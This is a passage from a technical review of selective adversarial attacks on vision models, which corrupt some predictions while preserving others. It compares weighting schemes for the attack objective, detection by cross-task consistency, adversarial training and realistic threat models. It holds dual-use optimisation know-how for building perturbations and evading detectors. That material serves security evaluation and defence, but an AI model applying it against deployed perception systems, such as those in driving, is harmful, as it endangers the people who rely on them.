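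Another reason is that there are some good attacks, such as the imaginary fifth attack, that no fixed weights select. Three more imaginary attacks help show whether adjusting the weight solves this problem.

| Attack | Negative attacked loss | Protected loss |
|---|---|---|
| A | −4 | 2 |
| B | −1.5 | 1 |
| C (image unchanged) | 0 | 0 |

A, B and C are all Pareto optimal. With weight w on the protected loss, their weighted sums are −4 + 2w, −1.5 + w and 0. B has a lower sum than A only if w is above 2.5, and a lower sum than C only if w is below 1.5, so no value of w gives B the lowest sum. On a graph of the two losses, the straight line from A to C passes through (−2, 1), which is better than B. *Pareto Multi-Task Learning* (2019) makes the general point that weighted sums find solutions only on the convex part of a Pareto front.

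Adjusting w doesn't necessarily help. Suppose the attacker wants a protected loss of at most 1, so they raise w when the protected loss is above 1 and lower w when the loss is below 1. If the attacker minimises the sum exactly each time, any w below 2 gives A, which breaks the limit, and any w above 2 gives C, which does nothing. So w moves back and forth across 2, and the attacker never gets B. An attack that takes small steps might pass near B, but minimising the sum wouldn't keep it there.

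Changing the form of the objective does help. A large enough penalty that applies only when the protected loss exceeds 1 selects B, just as a similar penalty selected the fifth attack. The Tchebycheff method, which minimises the largest weighted distance from ideal values, can also select B. With ideal values of −4 and 0 and protection weighted double, the largest weighted distances are 4 for A, 2.5 for B and 4 for C.

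It is hard to know how much this matters in practice. *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (2023) gives exact conditions under which weighted sums can reach the whole front, for networks with too little capacity to fit every task, and treats failure to reach it as an inherent limitation. But the limitation concerns which trade-offs the weights can reach, as Khosrowshahli, Park and colleagues (2026) point out in *Exploring the Potential of Multi-objective Optimization for Single-task Model Learning*. It doesn't imply that another method will find a better solution. Belavadi and colleagues' weight sweep can't show how much the limitation matters for selective attacks, since trying more fixed weights would never reveal an attack like B.

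### The case for fixed weights

In a network with a shared backbone, fixed weights avoid the extra backward passes and storage that comparing gradients usually requires. *Gradient-Based Multi-Objective Deep Learning* divides adaptive methods into gradient balancing, which has this extra computation and storage, and loss balancing, which needs only the loss values and runs about as fast as a fixed sum.

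Researchers who train multi-task networks have tested whether the extra computation is worthwhile. In *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022) compared the plain sum of the task losses with several specialised optimisers, including MGDA. When they trained the plain sum with the standard protections against overfitting used in single-task training, no optimiser consistently beat it on image tasks or in reinforcement learning. *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* (2022) reports that sums with well-chosen weights also match the specialised optimisers on a range of language and vision tasks.

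Gama and Grassi (2025), in *Uniform Loss vs. Specialized Optimization*, found that whether a specialised optimiser beat equal weights depended on the problem. On Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes, equal weights matched the specialised optimiser when the network had two tasks and seven object classes. The optimiser did better when they added a third task, and its lead grew with 19 classes. Equal weights tended to fall behind on problems where the task gradients pointed further away from their average. They also found that unequal fixed weights could still compete.

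Even efficient searches for those weights need several training runs, according to *AutoScale* (2025). In *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale* (2023), the best weights were similar across networks of different sizes. For one pair of image datasets, the best weight always fell between 0.2 and 0.4. An attacker could try to shorten the search by tuning weights on a small substitute model.

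The latest results are mixed. Khosrowshahli and colleagues trained a model to modify molecules. Treating its three rewards as separate objectives raised the share of molecules that met all three criteria from 23.5% to 54.1%. But in image classification with some rare classes, most of the gain came from giving every class equal weight in an ordinary sum. One gradient-balancing method improved an image model with five objectives but made a version with three objectives worse. The multi-objective methods increased running time by 2% to 64%.

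This evidence only partly applies to attacks. Kurin and colleagues suggest that specialised optimisers help partly by reducing overfitting, which isn't a concern when an attacker perturbs one image for a known model. The objectives probably also conflict more in a selective attack than in training, where a large enough network can often improve at every task. If Gama and Grassi's pattern holds for attacks, equal weights should do badly in selective attacks, but tuned weights might not.

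### An adaptive rule for selective attacks

Guo and colleagues tested both kinds of weights in their stealthy multi-task attack, which limits each protected loss to its clean value. With vᵢ as the positive weight on protected task i, the attack minimises −L_att + Σ vᵢLᵢ. After each PGD step, it updates every protective weight:

vᵢ ← vᵢ + λᵢ · ( Lᵢ(x + δ) − Lᵢ(x) ).

The weight rises when the protected loss is above its clean value and falls when the loss is below that value. Suppose the weight vᵢ is 1, its step size λᵢ is 0.5 and the clean loss is 0.2. If the loss is 0.6 after one step and 0.3 after the next, the weight rises to 1.2 and then to 1.25. Whenever the loss is within its limit, the attack also multiplies λᵢ by a factor below 1 to help the weight settle.

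The rule resembles a squared penalty on broken limits, but it also counts past violations. The penalty, (ρ/2) · max(0, Lᵢ − uᵢ)², has the same gradient as a protective weight of ρ · max(0, Lᵢ − uᵢ). That weight falls to zero as soon as the loss is back within its limit uᵢ, so if the attack keeps pushing against the limit, the loss settles slightly above it. Guo and colleagues' rule adds up the violations from all the steps so far, so the weight can stay high after the violation has gone. Optimisation researchers call this method dual ascent. In a well-behaved problem, the weight approaches the multiplier at the exact solution, such as the 0.64 in the two-pixel example.

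The rule differs from textbook dual ascent in two ways that could cause trouble. First, as written, it lets the weights go below zero, which textbook versions prevent. A protected loss that stays below its limit for long enough could therefore get a negative weight, and the attack would then optimize to raise that loss. Second, shrinking λᵢ can make the rule slow to react. With a factor of 0.9, for example, 20 steps within the limit reduce λᵢ to 12% of its starting value, and a later violation would then hardly change the weight.

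### Hand-tuned and adaptive weights compared

Guo and colleagues compared this rule with hand-tuned fixed weights. On NYUv2, a collection of indoor scenes, the network segments the image into objects, estimates depth and estimates the direction each surface faces (its "normal"). These are the results for attacks on segmentation with an L∞ budget of 4/255. Higher segmentation scores and lower errors mean more accurate predictions.

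| Attack | Segmentation score | Depth error | Surface-normal error |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 46.56 | 40.57 | 23.41 |
| plain PGD | 17.04 | 63.80 | 30.97 |
| selective, hand-tuned weights | 18.30 | 37.30 | 23.22 |
| selective, adaptive weights | 18.33 | 37.45 | 23.31 |

Protecting the other two tasks hardly weakens the attack. The segmentation score falls by 28.2 points, compared with 29.5 without protection, and both protected tasks score slightly better than on clean images. Fixed and adaptive weights perform almost equally well. Across both datasets, three target tasks and three budgets, the fixed, hand-tuned weights gave the stronger PGD L∞ attack in 10 of 18 cases and the adaptive weights in 8.

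The main benefit of the adaptive rule is therefore that it avoids repeated trial runs, but it may be less dependable. Guo and colleagues repeated the tests with an iterated fast-gradient attack, which is nearly the same as PGD under L∞. For attacks on depth at a budget of 4/255, the plain attack gave an error of 167.40 with both methods, and hand-tuned weights gave 165.27 and 164.99. Adaptive weights gave 168.69 with PGD but only 139.30 with the fast-gradient method. A likely reason for the lower error is the rule's settings, which are the starting λᵢ and the factor that shrinks it.

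The adaptive rule can set different weights for different inputs, so it should have produced clearly better attacks if the best weights vary a lot between inputs. Perhaps they vary little in these networks, or perhaps the rule doesn't find them before the attack ends.

### When the selective attack beats the plain one

On Cityscapes, the adaptive selective attack looks stronger than plain PGD. At an L∞ budget of 4/255, plain PGD lowers the segmentation score from 54.20 to 20.48, and the adaptive attack lowers it to 17.08. The adaptive attack degrades the target task more than plain PGD in all nine combinations of three target tasks and three L∞ budgets.

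As on UTKFace, the plain attack must have missed a better solution, because the plain attacker could have used the selective attacker's perturbation.

One possible cause is that PGD keeps increasing the loss on pixels that are already wrong, which doesn't lower the segmentation score. But the largest gap is on disparity, a measure of depth from two camera views, where the plain attack raised the error to 490 and the selective one to 644. Networks usually learn disparity by minimising the absolute error, which is also the score here. If the plain attack maximised that error, its search failed to find a perturbation as strong as the selective attack's.

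The L∞ steps may be the cause, because under L2 budgets the plain attack is stronger in all six Cityscapes cases. L∞ attacks use only the signs of the gradient, and a second loss term changes some of those signs, which might free an image that was stuck. To check, researchers could restart the plain attack from the selective attack's result. Until then, the L2 results better indicate how much protecting some predictions weakens the attack. At an L2 budget of 10, the plain attack lowers the segmentation score to 10.52 and the adaptive selective attack to 14.25.

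### Attacks in which every goal is a failure

More evidence about adaptive weights comes from attacks that have several goals but don't try to preserve any predictions. Bui and colleagues tried to fool four image classifiers, all trained to resist attacks, with one perturbation. The table gives the percentage of CIFAR-10 images on which an attack using the cross-entropy loss fooled all four.

| Weighting method | Four different architectures | Four ResNet18 networks |
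|---|---|---|
| equal weights | 28.2 | 28.2 |
| MGDA | 25.2 | 32.5 |
| conflict removal (PCGrad) | 28.3 | 28.3 |
| CAGrad | 30.2 | 35.2 |
| TA-MOO | 38.0 | 41.0 |

MGDA did worse than equal weights on the mixed group because it gave more than half of the total weight to one network, EfficientNet. MGDA gives more weight to smaller gradients, and EfficientNet's gradients had an average length of about 1, while those of the other three networks averaged between 4 and 7. The resulting attack fooled EfficientNet on 56% of images but GoogLeNet on only 37%. MGDA beat equal weights on the four ResNet18 networks, whose gradients were more similar in length.

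TA-MOO, Bui and colleagues' own method, adds a term to the MGDA calculation that discourages weight on goals the attack has already met. If u goals are still unmet, the term is proportional to

Σ wᵢ² over the met goals + (1/u) · (1 − Σ wᵢ over the unmet goals)².

Because the weights add up to 1, this is zero only when the met goals have no weight. Raising the strength of the term from 1 to 100 increased the share of images on which TA-MOO fooled all four different networks from 29% to 38%.

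The gain also depends on the loss. TA-MOO beat equal weights by 9.8 percentage points with cross-entropy but by only 4.3 with a Carlini–Wagner loss, so a better loss can apparently provide some of the benefit of better weights. On ImageNet, the gain over equal weights was only 0.1 points when the attack targeted a chosen wrong class on three robust networks. It was 15 points when any wrong class would do and one of the three networks had no defences. The undefended network is very easy to fool, and an equal-weight sum can waste effort by raising its loss further.

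TA-MOO took 1.96 seconds per image, about three times as long as equal weights (0.64 seconds). The extra time probably doesn't fully explain its success, since AutoAttack, a sequence of four standard attacks, fooled all four different networks on only 30.7% of images.

The goals can also be different loss functions for the same failure. Guo, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *MOS-Attack*, combined eight losses, each a different way of measuring how wrong one classifier is. When the attack builds a single perturbation, it maximises a smooth version of the smallest loss:

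−μ · log Σᵢ exp(−fᵢ/μ).

The gradient of this expression is a weighted sum of the eight gradients, with weights proportional to exp(−fᵢ/μ), so the lowest loss gets the most weight. For example, when μ = 1, losses of 1 and 3 get weights of 0.88 and 0.12. This is a form of loss balancing, so it needs only one backward pass.

A version with five perturbations per image did about as well as eight separate attacks, one for each loss. Its success rate was higher on 10 of 17 models, and the difference was never more than 0.2 percentage points. The choice of losses made a bigger difference. On one CIFAR-10 model, a single perturbation succeeded on 31.2% of images with three standard losses and on 33.5% with three better-chosen ones.

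These results provide little evidence about conflicting aims, because the eight losses can mostly be maximized together. About 60% of the main perturbations came close to the highest value found for every loss at once. Guo, Gong and colleagues also don't compare their method with a fixed sum of the same losses. Using several perturbations wouldn't help a selective attacker, who needs one image that meets all the goals.

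### Removing conflict between gradients

PCGrad, the conflict-removal method in Bui and colleagues' table, changes the gradients instead of choosing weights. If two gradients are at an obtuse angle, it removes from each one the part that points against the other, then adds the results. In the earlier two-pixel example, the gradients (3, 0) and (−1, 1) become (1.5, 1.5) and (0, 1), so the step is −(1.5, 2.5). Per unit of step length, the attacked loss rises by 1.54 and the protected loss falls by 0.34. The equal-weight sum raises the attacked loss faster but also raises the protected loss.

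PCGrad changes gradients only when they conflict. The networks in Bui and colleagues' tests all learned the same task, so the gradients for fooling them may seldom have conflicted, which probably explains why PCGrad's results were so close to those of equal weights.

In *DRIFT*, Tae and Lee (2026) found much stronger conflict. They attacked a model that builds its output in ten steps, and each goal was to disturb one of those steps. The gradients for the first and last steps pointed in partly opposite directions, with a cosine of about −0.35. They measured cancellation by dividing the length of the summed gradient by the sum of the individual gradients' lengths, so a ratio of 1 means no cancellation.

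| Number of goals | Ratio, plain sum | Ratio, PCGrad | Success, plain sum | Success, PCGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 92% | 100% |
| 5 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 77% | 100% |
| 10 | 0.45 | 0.74 | 14.9% | 30.9% |

Removing conflict fully restored the attack with five goals but not with ten. A likely cause of the failures is that the combined direction makes little progress on the goals that matter most. The shorter gradient can't be the direct cause, because this attack uses only the gradient's signs, so its step size doesn't depend on the gradient's length.

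The size of the improvement is uncertain. In Tae and Lee's main experiments, the plain sum succeeded on average 77.5% of the time with three goals and 79.7% with five, and the results varied widely between runs. Pursuing only the first goal worked 99.8% of the time, so dropping goals was simpler than reconciling them. An attacker who must preserve a prediction can't drop it permanently, though ignoring it while it is safe might help.

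Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) also tested PCGrad in *Architecture-Agnostic Feature Synergy for Universal Defense Against Heterogeneous Generative Threats*. They perturbed face photos so that image generators could not edit them properly, and measured how similar the results were to normal output, where lower similarity means more disruption. In a test on a diffusion model and a generative adversarial network, PCGrad lowered similarity compared with the plain sum, from 0.68 to 0.66 for the diffusion model and from 0.65 to 0.62 for the adversarial network. When a different kind of generator replaced the adversarial network, PCGrad helped slightly against the diffusion model but raised similarity for the new generator from 0.80 to 0.82.

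One would expect small effects here, because Zhang, Gao and colleagues describe the gradients as nearly at right angles, and PCGrad hardly changes such gradients. They did much better with new losses that push every generator's internal features towards those of one target image. The first two similarities fell to 0.51 and 0.52 with those losses and an equal-weight sum of gradients scaled to length 1.

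### What carries over to attack-and-protect losses

| Method | What determines the combination | Backward passes per step in a shared network | Goals in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weighted sum | the attacker's choice | one | attack and protect |
| Guo and colleagues' adaptive rule | violations of the limits so far | one | attack and protect |
| Smooth minimum in *MOS-Attack* | current losses | one | all failures |
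| MGDA | gradients | one per goal | all failures |
| TA-MOO | gradients and which goals are met | one per goal | all failures |
| PCGrad | gradients | one per goal | all failures |

TA-MOO's principle of ignoring goals already met seems the most useful for selective attacks. At the start, the protected predictions are usually right and the attacked ones have not yet failed, so nearly all the weight would go to the attack. Weight would shift to a protected prediction only after it had gone wrong. This would let the attacker make confident protected predictions less confident without flipping them, which steepest common descent cannot do. A safety margin would help by starting protection before a prediction flips.

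MGDA's successes are less likely to carry over to attacks that must also preserve predictions. When Bui and colleagues looked for one perturbation to fool a group of eight images, MGDA succeeded on 35.9% of images, compared with 30.3% for equal weights. MGDA gives more weight to objectives with smaller gradients, and in the groups they examined, those were the images that the attack had not yet fooled. The gradient of a cross-entropy protective loss instead grows as a protected prediction gets closer to failing, so MGDA would reduce the weight on protection just when it was needed.

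Adaptive weights may also have a benefit that average scores don't show. On the four different networks, TA-MOO raised the average success rate per network by only 2.8 percentage points over equal weights, but raised the share of images that fooled all four by 9.8 points. Guo and colleagues report only a separate average for each task, so their hand-tuned and adaptive attacks could have similar averages but differ in how often they damage the target task and spare the others on the same image.

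Neither Belavadi and colleagues nor Guo and colleagues solve for steepest-descent weights. Mahmood and Elhamifar's 2024 multi-label attack comes closest, because it can use the common descent direction for gradients scaled to length 1. It beats a weighted sum by a large margin on VOC, which is good evidence for using the gradients to decide how to combine attack and protection. But the method also uses projection, so we can't tell from this result how much the steepest-descent step contributes.

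## Does protection make an attack harder to detect or defend against?

Researchers often call selective attacks stealthy because preserving some predictions leaves fewer errors for people to notice. A detector, a program that looks for altered inputs, might still catch them. Guo and colleagues call an attack stealthy if no protected task's loss rises above its value on unaltered inputs, and Zhe and colleagues measure stealth by how much accuracy the non-targeted tasks lose. Belavadi and colleagues argue that implausible age predictions may "raise alarms", but they don't test their attack against a detector.

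### What different checks would notice

Preserved outputs help the attacker most if the defender only counts errors. Suppose an attack lowered a classifier's accuracy by 79 points on three of ImageNet's 1,000 classes and didn't affect the rest. Overall accuracy would fall by only 0.24 points, which a defender could easily attribute to chance. Published attacks aren't this precise. The aircraft attack by Zhang and colleagues, for instance, also noticeably lowered accuracy on the other 997 classes.

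Over-protection can mislead this defender further. *With False Friends Like These, Who Can Notice Mistakes?* (2020) studies "hypocritical examples", inputs altered slightly so that a model gets right what it would otherwise get wrong, and finds them easy to make. When Belavadi and colleagues attacked the gender and glasses classifiers on CelebA and protected the age classifier, a defender watching only the age classifier would have seen it improve.

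Protecting some predictions doesn't help an attacker evade checks that examine only the image, such as a search for unusual pixel patterns. Protection could even make the attack easier for these checks to detect, since it often requires a larger perturbation.

Protecting some predictions can make an attack easier to detect if the defender compares outputs with each other. For example, a preserved "car" label contradicts a missing "vehicle" label. The outputs of two tasks that describe the same scene should also agree, so the defender can compare the damaged output with the intact one.

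### Checking whether two tasks agree

Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026), in *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, built a detector on this idea for driving scenes. One network draws a box around each object (object detection), and another outlines each object's shape (instance segmentation). An object counts as a match if both networks give it the same label and put it in nearly the same place. The agreement score combines the share of each network's objects that have a match, and it simplifies to

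C = 2 × matches / (objects from detection + objects from segmentation).

A score of 1 means every object has a match. If the score is below a chosen threshold, the detector flags the photo as altered.

Chen and colleagues tested all 30 pairings of six detection models and five segmentation models on 1,000 photos from the driving dataset BDD100K. They attacked each model with 40 steps of PGD and an L∞ budget of 16/255. They report the AUC, the chance that a random altered photo gets a lower agreement score than a random clean one. Guessing would give 50%. Every pair scored above 85%, most above 95%, and the best reached 99.9%.

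The table gives results for one pair. The accuracy columns show mean average precision, a standard score out of 100.

| Photos | Detection accuracy | Segmentation accuracy | Agreement score |
|---|---|---|---|
| clean | 29.8 | 19.8 | 0.91 |
| attack on detection | 0.04 | 7.1 | 0.10 |
| attack on segmentation | 18.2 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| attack on both | 0.12 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| attack on both by someone who knows the defence | 1.2 | 2.7 | 0.52 |

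Attacks on a single task leave the least agreement between the two networks. One network misses real objects and reports imaginary ones while the other still finds many of the real ones, so few objects match. The networks also disagreed in a road test with an altered stop sign. At 25 and 20 metres, the sign fooled the detection network but not the segmentation network, and the attack detector logged an attack.

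The last row of the table is for an attacker who knows that the defender compares the outputs and so tries to keep them consistent. This attack raised the agreement score but did slightly less damage to both tasks. The AUC fell as the attacker put more effort into consistency, but only to 0.95.

### Why a selective attack might still get through

A defender can't tell from a high AUC how many false alarms to expect. Chen and colleagues report a detection rate of 99.9% for one of the best pairs but don't give the false-alarm rate at that threshold. Their system processes 20 images a second, so a false-alarm rate of 1% would mean 12 false alarms a minute.

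None of their attacks explicitly protected the second task, either. The attack on detection also cut segmentation accuracy from 19.8 to 7.1. The AUC was lower for pairs of dissimilar networks, where attacks spread least from one to the other, although one would expect protection to increase the disagreement. This may be because those pairs already agreed less on clean photos. Some of the attacks were also weaker. Two models built on the Swin transformer kept accuracies of 1.5 and 2.8 when attacked directly, while the other nine kept at most 0.18.

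The attacks also ruined the whole target task, which a selective attacker may not need to do. Suppose both networks find the same ten objects and an attack hides one pedestrian from the detection network. The agreement score is then 2 × 9 / (9 + 10) = 0.95, higher than the clean average of 0.91 in the table. An alarm for any unmatched pedestrian would catch this attack, but it would also go off whenever the networks disagreed about a pedestrian in a clean photo.

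*Detecting Adversarial Perturbations in Multi-Task Perception* (Klingner, Ravi Kumar and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier detector, with thresholds set to allow false alarms on 5% of clean photos. It compares the edges of objects in the photo, the network's segmentation and its depth estimate, and flags the photo if at least two of the three comparisons look wrong. The table shows the percentage of PGD-altered photos it caught in two driving collections, KITTI and Cityscapes. Strength is the root-mean-square change in pixel values, on a scale of 0 to 255.

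| Attacked task | KITTI, strength 4 | KITTI, strength 8 | Cityscapes, strength 2 | Cityscapes, strength 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| segmentation | 31 | 71 | 37 | 85 |
| depth | 16 | 64 | 23 | 75 |
| both | 26 | 74 | 39 | 84 |
| both, with knowledge of the detector | 28 | 77 | 38 | 83 |

Attacking one task was no easier to detect than attacking both, probably because this detector also compares each output with the photo, so it can detect a failure even when both tasks fail together. It also reacts to disturbances that aren't attacks, such as random noise of strength 4, which set it off on 99% of Cityscapes photos. Preserving one task would therefore probably make little difference to detection here, but small perturbations are much harder to detect. At strength 1, the detector caught only 5–11% of altered photos, hardly more than its false-alarm rate.

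### Attacks on adversarially trained classifiers

Klingner and colleagues suggest handling small perturbations with more robust training. The usual method is adversarial training, which adds attacked images to the training data. Belavadi and colleagues tried it on their four CelebA concepts. They used MobileNet instead of the larger ResNet50 because an adversarially trained ResNet50 didn't reach reasonable clean accuracy for gender and "pretty". These are the accuracies, in percent, before and after an ordinary PGD attack on each classifier.

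| Concept | Clean, standard | Clean, adversarially trained | Attacked, standard | Attacked, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| age | 88.13 | 79.66 | 0.00 | 25.34 |
| "pretty" | 81.58 | 76.35 | 0.00 | 47.99 |
| glasses | 99.60 | 93.04 | 0.75 | 6.96 |
| gender | 98.85 | 97.29 | 0.00 | 42.57 |

When Belavadi and colleagues ran their selective attack under L∞, adversarially trained classifiers resisted both the attack and the protection better than standard ones did. Protection still worked most of the time, but over-protection was rare. This may be because adversarial training makes predictions less sensitive to small changes in the image, including changes meant to keep a prediction correct. Adversarial training also reduced clean accuracy on every concept, by 8.5 points for age.

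The adversarially trained glasses classifier's scores look suspicious, because it reached 93.04% in validation but only 50.35% on the 993 clean photos chosen for the attacks. Belavadi and colleagues attribute this to unstable accuracy in adversarially trained models. Another explanation is that the classifier may answer "no glasses" for every clean photo. About half of the 993 photos show glasses, so it would be right about half the time, and 500 correct answers out of 993 is 50.35%. It would also score 93.04% in validation if that share of the validation photos showed no glasses. An attack that flipped every answer would then reduce accuracy to 6.96%, which is the figure in the table.

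Under attack, the gender classifier scored 42.57% and the age classifier 25.34%. These scores are close to the shares of all CelebA photos that show men (about 42%) and people not labelled as young (about 23%). The attack may have made each classifier give the same answer for every photo, in which case the remaining accuracy isn't evidence of resistance. Separate accuracies for each true label would show whether this happened.

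The test suggests that selective attacks can still succeed against adversarially trained networks, and Guo and colleagues also report success against adversarially trained multi-task networks. But the test can't show how much adversarial training helps, because it covers one network design and one dataset, and the selective results appear only as bar charts. It also doesn't show whether training on selective attacks would work better than training on ordinary ones.

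### Monitoring without true labels

A defender often can't measure accuracy, because nobody labels the inputs a model receives during use. The problem is worse for models that keep adjusting themselves to those inputs, since an attacker's inputs can influence the adjustments. *Sample-Wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-Time Adaptation* (Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) studies what monitoring can detect in such systems.

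An attack that pushes a whole class towards one label shows up as a spike in how often the model predicts that label, but an attack that affected only selected inputs caused almost no such spike. On a set of small, artificially corrupted photos, the overall mix of predicted labels differed from normal by a KL divergence of 0.006, compared with over 0.03 for a class-wide attack. Discarding inputs the model was unsure about didn't help either, because the model was more certain about the attacker's inputs than about ordinary ones.

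Two other signals may be more useful. The selective attack also changed how certain the model was about other inputs and how consistently it labelled slightly transformed copies of the same input. These changes were smaller than those caused by one competing attack but larger than those caused by another, which succeeded less often. A defender could monitor both signals without labels, but would first need to know how much they normally vary. Averaging the model's weights over time cut the attack's success rate to about 13%, though a modified attack raised it to about 41%.

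### What a real attacker would need

Most selective attacks assume white-box access, which outsiders seldom have. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) surveyed 271 people who work with AI. Of these, 75.5% said that outsiders couldn't access their model. Outsiders could submit inputs to the model in 34.6% of cases, but could both submit inputs and access the model itself in only 4.1%.

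Those figures describe one project per respondent. A selective attacker needs access to every attacked and protected model, which can't be more common than access to one of them and is probably rarer. An attacker who queries the models instead of reading their weights also has to reach each one. In the survey, 36.5% of respondents allowed outsiders no queries, and about 16% allowed fewer than 100. However, 48.1% said they fine-tune models from third parties, which gives some support to Zhe and colleagues' assumption that an attacker may know a system's backbone without knowing the rest.

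Real attackers may not use gradients. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on network intrusion detection, cites earlier work that found no concrete evidence of real intruders using gradients to evade detection. Simpler changes that require no knowledge of the model are more practical for intruders.

An attacker without access to the models can build the perturbation on substitute models and hope that it transfers. This can work very well against a single target, but *Contract And Conquer* (2026) notes that success isn't guaranteed. A selective attacker needs the damage to transfer to the target but not to the protected models, which is difficult if they are similar. *STROKE* (2026) reports moderate transfer between related convolutional networks and less between convolutional networks and transformers. In the driving tests by Chen and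 colleagues, an attack on a detection network with a ResNet-50 backbone cut the accuracy of a segmentation network with the same type of backbone from 19.8 to 1.5. The accuracy of a detection network with a Swin backbone fell less, from 31.8 to 17.0, but this was still far too much damage to go unnoticed.

Attacks through a camera are harder still. *STROKE* succeeded on 99% of digital images but only 46% of photographed ones, even at a fixed distance of 20 centimetres with no tilt. That attack only had to cause an error, while a selective attack would also have to keep the protected predictions correct in the photograph.

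### What evaluators should report

Evaluators should report accuracy for each class and task, before and after the attack, because an average can hide complete failure on a few classes. They should also count the images on which the attack meets all its goals at once. For a binary classifier, separate results for each true label would show whether the model always gives the same answer.

The tests should also include models that the attack neither targets nor protects. Khan and colleagues found that perturbations designed to fool several classifiers transferred more easily to other classifiers, so good results on the protected models may not extend to the rest of a system.

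Evaluators should report results at several weights or limits, all within the same perturbation budget, because one pair of accuracies isn't enough to describe the trade-off. On UTKFace, an evaluator who tried only the weights that most favoured protection would have greatly underestimated the L2 attack on gender.

Tests of a detector should give its false-alarm rate at a fixed threshold and its detection rate at several perturbation strengths. They should include an attack that explicitly protects the second task, and one that changes a single object and leaves the rest of the scene unchanged.
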